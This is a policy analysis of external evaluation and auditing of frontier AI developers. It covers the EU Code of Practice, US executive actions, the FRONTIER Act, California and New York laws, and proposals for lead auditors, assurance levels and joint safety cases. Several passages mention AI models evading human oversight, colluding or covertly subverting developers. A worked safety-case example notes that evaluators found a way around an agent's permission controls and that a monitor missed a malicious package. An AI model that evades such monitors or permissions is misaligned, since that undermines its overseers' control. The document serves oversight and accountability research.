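The review must cover the model's systemic risks, and the Code defines both "model" and "systemic risk" broadly. A "model" generally includes every version that contributes to the risk, even those with few or no safeguards. Possible sources of risk include evading human oversight, automating AI research and "colluding" with other AI systems. Evaluators are also entitled to "adequate" access, a vague term that the access levels AL1 to AL3 are meant to make precise.

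The Code does not make anyone responsible for checking that the outside reviews together cover all these risks. But a developer has to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The office could use these records to map what the evaluations cover more fully than any outsider could. The public would see only a summary, without commercially sensitive material.

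The AI Office has also started to define who counts as a qualified evaluator. At an online workshop on July 15, 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test for systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. In its October report on the workshop, the European Commission wrote that the proposal drew positive feedback and some concerns, and that participants suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The office may still change its views. A score would give it a basis for questioning a developer's choice of evaluator, but the score's usefulness would depend largely on whether great expertise can make up for weak independence.

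### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a government review of models' hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

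Thirty days contain about 21 business days, just enough to meet AEF-1's guideline. But developers take part voluntarily, and the classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. Developers who take part do not choose their evaluator, because the agencies do the work themselves. The process also takes place just before release, too late to inform internal use.

The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while the agencies make the final decision. These centres do not rely on developers' money and already have secure facilities. An extra assessor would take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable.

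The White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass them. It is less clear why the rules on access and timing need to be secret. Without those rules, an outsider cannot tell which claims about a model's hacking ability the government has examined.

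### The White House accord

The document that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
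3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The third layer requires little, since each company needs only one outsider and picks its own. The choice between "auditor or evaluator" also matters, because an auditor might confirm that a monitor is running and that staff answer its alerts, while an evaluator such as METR would try to get past the monitor.

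A control can also work as designed and still be too weak. An evaluator who checked only whether controls worked as designed could, for instance, have given a clean report on the Anthropic monitor that would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package.

The board committee would see more of the reviews than anyone else. Its task is to make sure the company fixes the problems reviewers identify. The accord does not require the committee to look for questions that no reviewer examined, though a diligent committee could.

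*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned the faith in self-policing after that summer's hacking incidents.

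The accord may matter more politically than its wording suggests. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The president has now endorsed outside evaluation, and the accord suggests that Congress might one day write its steps into law.

### The FRONTIER Act

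The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

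The bill would create two separate checks on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
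| Main question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's handling of risk good enough? |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no financial interest between it and the company | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Who receives the report first | The company | The company and the Commerce Department, simultaneously |

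The largest developers would need both a compliance audit and an IVO assessment. OpenAI's audit would examine whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, something none of its current evaluators does. The IVO's assessment would also cover internal use of models.

IVO licensing would work as follows:

1. An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests, its methods, its staff and how it would have a developer correct a problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, grants a licence if the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
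2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it the unredacted records, systems and access to staff that it reasonably needs.
3. The IVO reports what it found, what it recommends and any important limits on its access.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

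Of all these rules, the bill comes closest to making someone responsible for the whole set of reviews. An IVO could hire specialists, such as SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking, but would remain fully responsible for the assessment. If neither specialist examined internal monitoring, the IVO could not blame the gap on their contracts. But it would not have to check reviews the developer had commissioned separately.

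The bill also covers a narrower range of risks than the EU's Code. It applies to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain autonomous attacks or crimes, or a model that escapes control.

Under the standard, risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, which evaluators are not trained to do. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use that forecast to justify a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable.

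Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small companies as the industry grows. But if training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model might need fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold, which officials could not lower to include it.

Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, the first assessments might not begin until 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first one with spare capacity received its licence.

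### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. It does not require an external evaluation. The law also protects whistleblowers, creates a way to report serious incidents to the state, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

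SB 53 can still turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because developers have to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that promised an outside test of every new model would have to have each one tested. This gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks describe external evaluation in vague terms, which would leave little to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it will not require them to commission an outside audit.

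Newsom signed two laws about evaluators on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of IVOs and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

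Under the final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one chooses and pays it. Payments can be at market rates but cannot depend on the result. California's test of independence is looser than the EU's. The Code rules out financial dependence on the developer, while SB 813 rules out operational and management dependence and requires IVOs to manage financial conflicts. An IVO with a single large client might therefore qualify in California but not under the Code.

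The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). If "covered AI audit" has the same meaning as in SB 813, it refers to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can hack a browser would probably not count, so Irregular and SecureBio might not need to register for much of their current work.

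AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while taking part in its audit. One METR evaluator did this at Anthropic, which is one of the conflicts Joe Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1 disclosures. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final law contains only the ban on job-seeking during an audit and a general ban on interests that would impair the auditor's independence.

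Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs, and Massachusetts is considering independent safety evaluations more broadly, according to CNBC (2026).

The FRONTIER Act could override part of this state legislation. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably fall under that ban. SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they mainly regulate auditors, but this is unclear from the text of the FRONTIER Act. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters cites uniform national standards as an advantage of the bill.

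### Whether licences would prevent rubber-stamping

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, introduced the IVO model in June 2025 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. A licensed evaluator that is too lenient could lose its licence. Fathom also expects competing IVOs to keep improving their methods, which would be harder if Congress wrote one method into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar argument for flexibility.

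The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The IVO can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO with doubts an incentive to write them down. Some IVOs might protect themselves by listing many minor concerns, but that is a smaller problem than IVOs leaving their doubts unreported.

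Critics can reply that the developer still picks the IVO and has an obvious reason to choose a licensed IVO known to be lenient over a strict one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked what would happen to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Losing a licence may seem a remote risk by comparison, since catastrophes are rare and an IVO's carelessness could go unnoticed for years.

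The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards against lenient assessments. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot quietly have it rewritten first. Officials can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, and the Government Accountability Office would study each year whether IVOs were really independent. But the bill does not require the government to assign IVOs, or require developers to rotate them, as the 2025 proposal for a pooled fund would. Regular repeat assessments by a second IVO would make leniency much riskier, but the bill lets officials decide whether to order them.

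Competition also requires enough evaluators. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now". Funding has begun to grow, with METR announcing about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the whole AI industry, which could exclude large candidates such as Accenture that have commercial ties to developers.

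A separate objection is that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations would be protected from even these claims, and nobody could sue it for property damage, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

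Without some protection from liability, a nonprofit might refuse work that could bankrupt it after a single disaster. But the bill gives IVOs more protection than this concern justifies. It covers an IVO that was merely careless, which removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be thorough. A cap on damages could have kept small evaluators in business while leaving them some liability for negligence.

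The protection in the FRONTIER Act does not cover developers, and SB 813 does not give them a safe harbour either. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit in its defence, which gives it a reason to hire an IVO voluntarily, but the court could still find it liable.

### The rules compared

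The table gives the position on December 5, 2026. The answers for the FRONTIER Act describe what would happen if Congress passed it.

| Rule | Must a developer use an outsider? | Who chooses? | What must the review cover? | Must anyone check that the reviews together are complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer | Systemic risks | No, but the AI Office can request the records |
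| Executive order of June 2026 | No | The government does the testing | Cyber capabilities | No |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally binding | The developer | Whether internal controls work as intended | No, but a board committee receives the reports |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, for large developers | The developer | Whether the company follows its safety framework | No |
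| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Whether protection against catastrophic risk is adequate | Partly: the IVO answers for its whole assessment, but not for other reviews |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it uses one | No required external review | No |
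| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it uses one | No required external review | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The developer, if it uses one | No required external review | No |

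## Proposals for coordinating or auditing the whole set of reviews

AI companies and the White House endorsed outside evaluators in September 2026 but left open how those evaluators should report and to whom, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Researchers have suggested several ways to make someone responsible for the whole set of reviews: an audit of the entire company, a consortium that assigns evaluations, or a single safety argument based on all the reviews. Auditors in other industries already do comparable work. The proposals differ in who oversees the whole set, what that person or body may see, and what happens when they find a gap.

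### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which an outside auditor would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. Specialists could do parts of the work as subcontractors, but a lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including its scope. If one firm tested for biological risks and another tested for hacking risks, the lead auditor would have to notice that nobody had examined the company's internal agents. The lead auditor should also see the findings of any security firm the developer hires separately.

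The proposal takes the company as its unit because a correct finding about one system can give a wrong impression of the rest. Its authors call this an "abstraction error" and describe four forms:

- The auditor examines the main public product while the company also runs riskier models internally or for particular customers.
- The company changes a filter, tool or prompt after the test, so the result no longer describes the system in use.
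- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe when the company combines them.
- The public product is well protected, but the model's weights or the training systems are not.

The Hugging Face attack fits the first description, because even a perfect evaluation of OpenAI's public models would not have covered the internal prototype behind most of it.

To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a developer that cannot account for its computing power may have training runs the auditor knows nothing about. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. None of the fifteen claims in the map of OpenAI's reviews concerns social harms, so the map would need at least one more row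 to cover this list of risks.

In a survey of outside assessments as they stood in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. Contracts were confidential and differed from one review to the next. The reviews each covered a single point in time and mostly examined models, with little attention to how the company handled risk. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI evaluation more broadly, with few existing resources addressing both how an organisation builds a system and what the system then does. Embedded evaluation has since given a few evaluators much deeper access, but only at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each arrangement still has its own terms.

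### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which describes how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion about a developer. The access levels AL1 to AL3 instead describe what an evaluator can do with one model.

| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, control of filters, a few internal documents | One AI system and the decisions about it | Very little: the auditor mostly takes the company at its word |
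| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access, full safety cases, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews | One or more systems and wider company practice | Can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, any relevant employee | Everything the company does | Can expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
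| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Full access for several separately chosen teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Everything, including checks on the hardware itself | Designed to withstand a determined, well-funded attempt to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but this would provide little information about the company's other models. The paper that proposes the AAL scale describes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first audits at this level.

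At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the developer's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one in use, and compares written rules with what staff do. It could confirm, for instance, that OpenAI followed its own release procedure for a particular model, which no outsider currently checks. The auditor could still miss problems in areas it did not sample.

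An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision without first negotiating whether it is in scope. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. The certificate lapses automatically if the company makes a material change. The main remaining assumptions are that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

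AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to exploit any chance to cheat. It is meant for uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Inspectors would test samples of hardware for tampering, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The paper describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, and AAL-3 as very difficult at best.

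The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with early investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, since it draws on months of access, internal records and interviews. But METR's November assessment covered only one question, the acceleration of research, and no developer is known to have had an AAL-2 audit across all the risks on the paper's list.

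Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The paper's rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation with Accenture is many times larger.

Under the proposal, an auditor that finds a gap must list in its report what it left out and why. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may. This goes further than Apollo's right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions limited its findings. But the auditor could not make the developer fix anything, so the pressure to do so would have to come from customers, insurers, investors and legislators. The proposal also includes a new oversight body, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors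 of listed companies, which could strip a careless auditor of its accreditation.

### A consortium that assigns the evaluations

An earlier proposal would put the overall view in a shared institution. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, wanted developers, evaluators and governments to coordinate evaluations through one international body. It would work roughly like this:

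1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains a large model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the planned computing power, whether the model is a "frontier" system or a less demanding "fringe" system.
3. For a frontier system, it gives each type of risk to evaluators certified for that risk.
4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approval or rejection.
5. If an evaluator discovers a new dangerous ability, the consortium warns other developers and evaluators, updates its standards and helps coordinate a response, which could include a pause.

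The consortium would see applications and evaluators' reports, but the proposal doesn't specify how much of a developer's internal records evaluators could examine. The consortium would set the fee for each kind of evaluation, which could attract evaluators to risks that too few of them chose to study. The proposal notes that American antitrust law might forbid this, and suggests that regulators could mandate the prices or make an exception.

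They proposed this design because of several problems in the field in 2023. They could list only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks. In their view, only the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective research, and the others had close ties to the companies they assessed. If developers could choose freely, evaluators with low standards would win the most business. Without coordination, half the evaluators might study deception while none studied concentration of power. Evaluators also had no common forum for discussing problems with their methods, and nobody had settled who should act when a test revealed a dangerous ability.

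Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that their proposed consortium could fail in several ways. It might turn into a lobby for its members or issue standards that nobody enforces. Companies might join to learn from rivals and contribute nothing. The consortium could also make coordination harder by adding another layer of communication. They suggested that it might start with a few willing evaluators and one developer.

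### What has been built since 2023

Evaluators and developers now each have their own organisations, but no shared one assigns work. The developers' organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes external assessments as a complement to internal ones. The companies' own teams assess a model's capabilities first and then its safeguards, so the developer keeps the overall view.

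The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations and a common standard, AEF-1. It does not divide risks among members such as SecureBio and Apollo, or publish a list of risks that all its members have neglected.

The 2023 worry about diversity also persists. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that many of the Forum's members share funders and people. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Such links do not show that either organisation's findings are wrong. But METR and Transluce are two of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, and closely linked groups may share assumptions about which risks deserve attention. An outsider with a different background might be more likely to notice what both had left out.

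Governments also have a network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed in November 2024. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members' aims differ. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

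The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance explains how to choose an existing test, draw out a model's best performance and check automatic grading against human judgement. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

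The guidance is useful, but it excludes tests of safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, and the help a model gives to human users. It also excludes the interpretation of results. None of the fifteen claims in OpenAI's map falls squarely within its scope, although, according to the guidance, much of its advice also applies to agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to address agents next. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing a whole product, which could help with configurations that nobody has examined. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. A developer could ask the same questions about each proposed review before commissioning it.

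Better methods make individual reviews more reliable and easier to compare, but the network's guidance does not make any member responsible for identifying what a company's reviews, taken together, have missed.

### One safety case for all the reviews

A safety case could connect reviews by different evaluators without a new institution. Each review would support a named claim, making it easy to see which claims had no review behind them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a step toward this, in which evaluators would try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the result. The principles address one danger, models that covertly subvert their developers, but the same structure could also cover biological risks, theft and the developer's own conduct.

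The developer would write the argument, and someone independent of the writing team, such as a lead evaluator, would keep reviewing it as a whole. Each evaluator would see the full set of claims but only the confidential evidence it needed for its own part. When a claim had no support, the developer could commission a review, weaken the claim or restrict the model's use until it had better evidence.

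The fragment below illustrates how part of such an argument might look. Its main claim is that OpenAI's internal coding agents are very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the company. OpenAI has not published this argument.

| Supporting claim | External evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A. Agents rarely attempt seriously harmful actions | UK AISI and Apollo on GPT-6 Astra; Apollo's embedded review | Results on the models now in internal use |
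| B. Permissions block most attempts | METR and Redwood found a potential way around them | A retest of the repair |
| C. Monitors catch attempts that get past the permissions | METR and Redwood, on the system of July 21 | A test of the current system |
| D. Staff stop the agent before it does harm | None | A first external review |

Claims C (monitors catch harmful attempts) and D (staff stop them in time) protect people only in combination. Suppose monitors catch 80% of the harmful attempts that reach them, and staff stop 90% of the caught attempts in time. The company then prevents 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and 28% get through. If staff stop only half of the caught attempts, 60% get through. The monitors perform equally well in both cases, so even an excellent review of C cannot make up for the lack of a review of D.

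The argument also shows connections that a coverage map may hide by listing A and C as separate rows. For example, Apollo's evidence for A partly depends on C, so if a later test found that the monitors missed a lot, everyone using the safety case would know to re-examine A as well.

However, a safety case reveals gaps only in its written claims. A safety case for OpenAI's agents from early 2026 might well have covered each agent separately, but not hundreds of them exchanging messages and attacking a target together. The developer also has an incentive to build the argument around the evidence it already has.

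A joint safety case for AI would need at least one evaluator to look for missing hazards and weak reasoning, rather than complete an assigned part of the case. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards open or unclassified, and that the independent adviser had supported it without properly checking the work.

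### Group audits and assurance maps

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company has subsidiaries in many countries. Local firms may audit the subsidiaries, but one group auditor signs the opinion on the accounts as a whole. Under ISA 600, the international standard for group audits, the group auditor works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and decides what work each part of the company requires. It checks that the local auditors are competent and independent, directs them and reviews their work. It remains responsible for the opinion even if a local auditor made the mistake. If it cannot get enough evidence about an important subsidiary, it has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one.

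The standard also deals with small errors that add up. If auditors tolerated an undetected error of up to $10 million in each of ten subsidiaries, the total could approach $100 million. The group auditor therefore sets a lower limit for each part than for the whole. AI evaluators could make the same mistake with risk. Suppose ten separate reviews each conclude that one route to catastrophe has only a 1% chance of occurring. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

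1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Each reviewer might reasonably rate the risk it examined as low even if the company's total risk were much too high. Nobody can yet estimate these risks precisely, but whoever combines the reviews should at least count the risks rated low.

Internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, use a simpler tool called an assurance map. It lists the main risks and shows who checks each one, including managers, compliance staff, the internal auditors and outside reviewers. Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the head of internal audit should coordinate with the others who provide assurance, and should take any breakdown in coordination to senior management and, if necessary, to the board.

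A coverage map of external evaluations shows only the checks done by outsiders. Adding the developer's own checks would distinguish claims the company has thoroughly tested without outside help from claims nobody has tested. An internal auditor could draw this fuller map immediately, because the job includes access to contracts and internal reports. An outside evaluator would still need to check the map, because the auditor is an employee of the developer.

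AI developers could adopt the central rule of financial group audits, which is that one named party is responsible for the whole audit and must say when the evidence is insufficient. But AI evaluation differs from financial auditing in several ways. Evaluators have not agreed on what is safe enough, whereas accountants share detailed rules on what correct accounts look like. Auditors can add amounts of money together, but evaluators can't simply add up the findings of separate reviews, because one broken monitor can weaken the conclusions of several at once. Company law usually gives financial auditors a right to information, while AI evaluators mostly depend on consent. A company can also list its subsidiaries far more easily than all the ways a new model might fail.

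Under ISA 600, the group auditor's report normally does not mention the local auditors. Following this practice for AI would be a step backwards for the public, because evaluators' own reports are often the best evidence of what a developer allowed them to do.

### How the proposals handle the six kinds of gap

The table describes each proposal as its supporters intend it to work. "Lead auditor with map" means applying the practices from finance and internal audit to an AI developer.

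| Gap | Company audit | Consortium | Joint safety case | Lead auditor with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review includes the risk | Found, if it belongs to one of the four types of risk | Found, if it is on the consortium's list | Found only if the argument names the risk | Found, if the risk is on the map |
| A version or stage of use goes untested | Partly found at AAL-2, mostly at AAL-3 | Partly found: covers training, but says little about internal use | Found, if the claims specify versions and stages | Found, if the map lists them |
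| A configuration goes untested | Partly found at AAL-2, mostly at AAL-3 | No specific remedy | Found, if the argument states the configuration | Found, if the map lists it |
| Each reviewer assumes that another has checked something | The lead auditor should find it | Dividing the work by risk could create this gap | Found, because the argument links the claims | The lead auditor should find it |
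| Nobody checks the company's own commitments | Found from AAL-2 | Outside its main task | The missing check shows, but someone still has to do it | Found, if the map lists the commitments |
| A review exists but the public cannot see the result | Partly filled by a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair | Depends on its disclosure rules | Filled only if the developer publishes the case | Not filled: the map is normally confidential |

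The word "if" appears so often in the table because most of the methods depend on a good initial list of risks. The higher levels of the 2026 proposal partly address this by letting auditors investigate anything that worries them, including risks that nobody listed at the start. The last row is the hardest to fill because it depends more on the terms of publication than on coordination. For example, a board committee could use a perfect map to identify every gap without disclosing any of them.

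The proposals are also compatible. A lead auditor could use a joint safety case to organise an AAL-2 audit, and a consortium could supply the specialists. The easiest part to introduce is the map with a named owner, since a developer could do so without new laws or institutions. But the developer could ignore an owner it appointed, so this would work best if the owner could report directly to the board and publish a list of unexamined claims.

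### Objections and replies

A single lead auditor would have great power. If it misjudged a risk or grew too close to the developer, its verdict could crowd out better ones. This is a good reason to separate coordination from judgement. The lead auditor could maintain the map of what the reviews cover and be responsible for its completeness, while each specialist kept the right to publish its own findings and disagree, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks. Under the auditing proposal, an AAL-4 audit would use several teams that share no dependencies. An oversight body could also have a second auditor repeat part of the work.

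Developers worry that a body that sees inside several companies would leak secrets from one to another. The risk is real for an auditor with access to training methods, and greater for a consortium whose members include rivals. Separate teams and on-site access, which some evaluators already use, would reduce it. A coordinator also needs less information than an evaluator. It does not need to know how a monitor works to record that METR tested it in July and that nobody has retested the repairs. A detailed list of unexamined safeguards could still help an attacker, so the public version might have to describe some entries in general terms.

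There may not be enough experts to audit every frontier developer, because the audits would compete for the same few people who now test models. The auditing proposal would draw on academics, pair large professional firms with small specialist groups, and let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work without leading the audit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would save the best evaluators for the most advanced models and use established tests for the rest. None of these measures would produce many experienced auditors within a year. In the meantime, it would make sense to spend some of the experts' limited time on the map, because it can stop evaluators from re-examining a well-tested claim while other claims have had no review.

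A grade for the whole company could also reassure people too much. Many readers would take "passed an AAL-2 audit" to mean "safe", just as investors often believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud. Broad conclusions are harder to support, too. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, brings in many more sources of variation. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point that applies as much to an auditor with access to every office as to an evaluator with a few days of testing. The best protection is to publish a result for each claim, with its date and exclusions, and to give no overall pass mark. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because companies would probably still advertise the grade.

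Finally, better coordination might remove overlap that is worth keeping, because comparing two reviews of the same claim can reveal mistakes in either. Internal auditors use assurance maps partly to avoid duplicate work, and a developer under time pressure would welcome a reason to drop a review. Gruetzemacher and colleagues criticize wasteful duplication but consider diversity and redundancy the two most powerful tools for making results reliable while the science is so uncertain. A coordinator should therefore deliberately assign two reviews to a few claims. Claims about OpenAI's monitors would be good candidates, because the evidence for several other claims depends on what the monitors catch.
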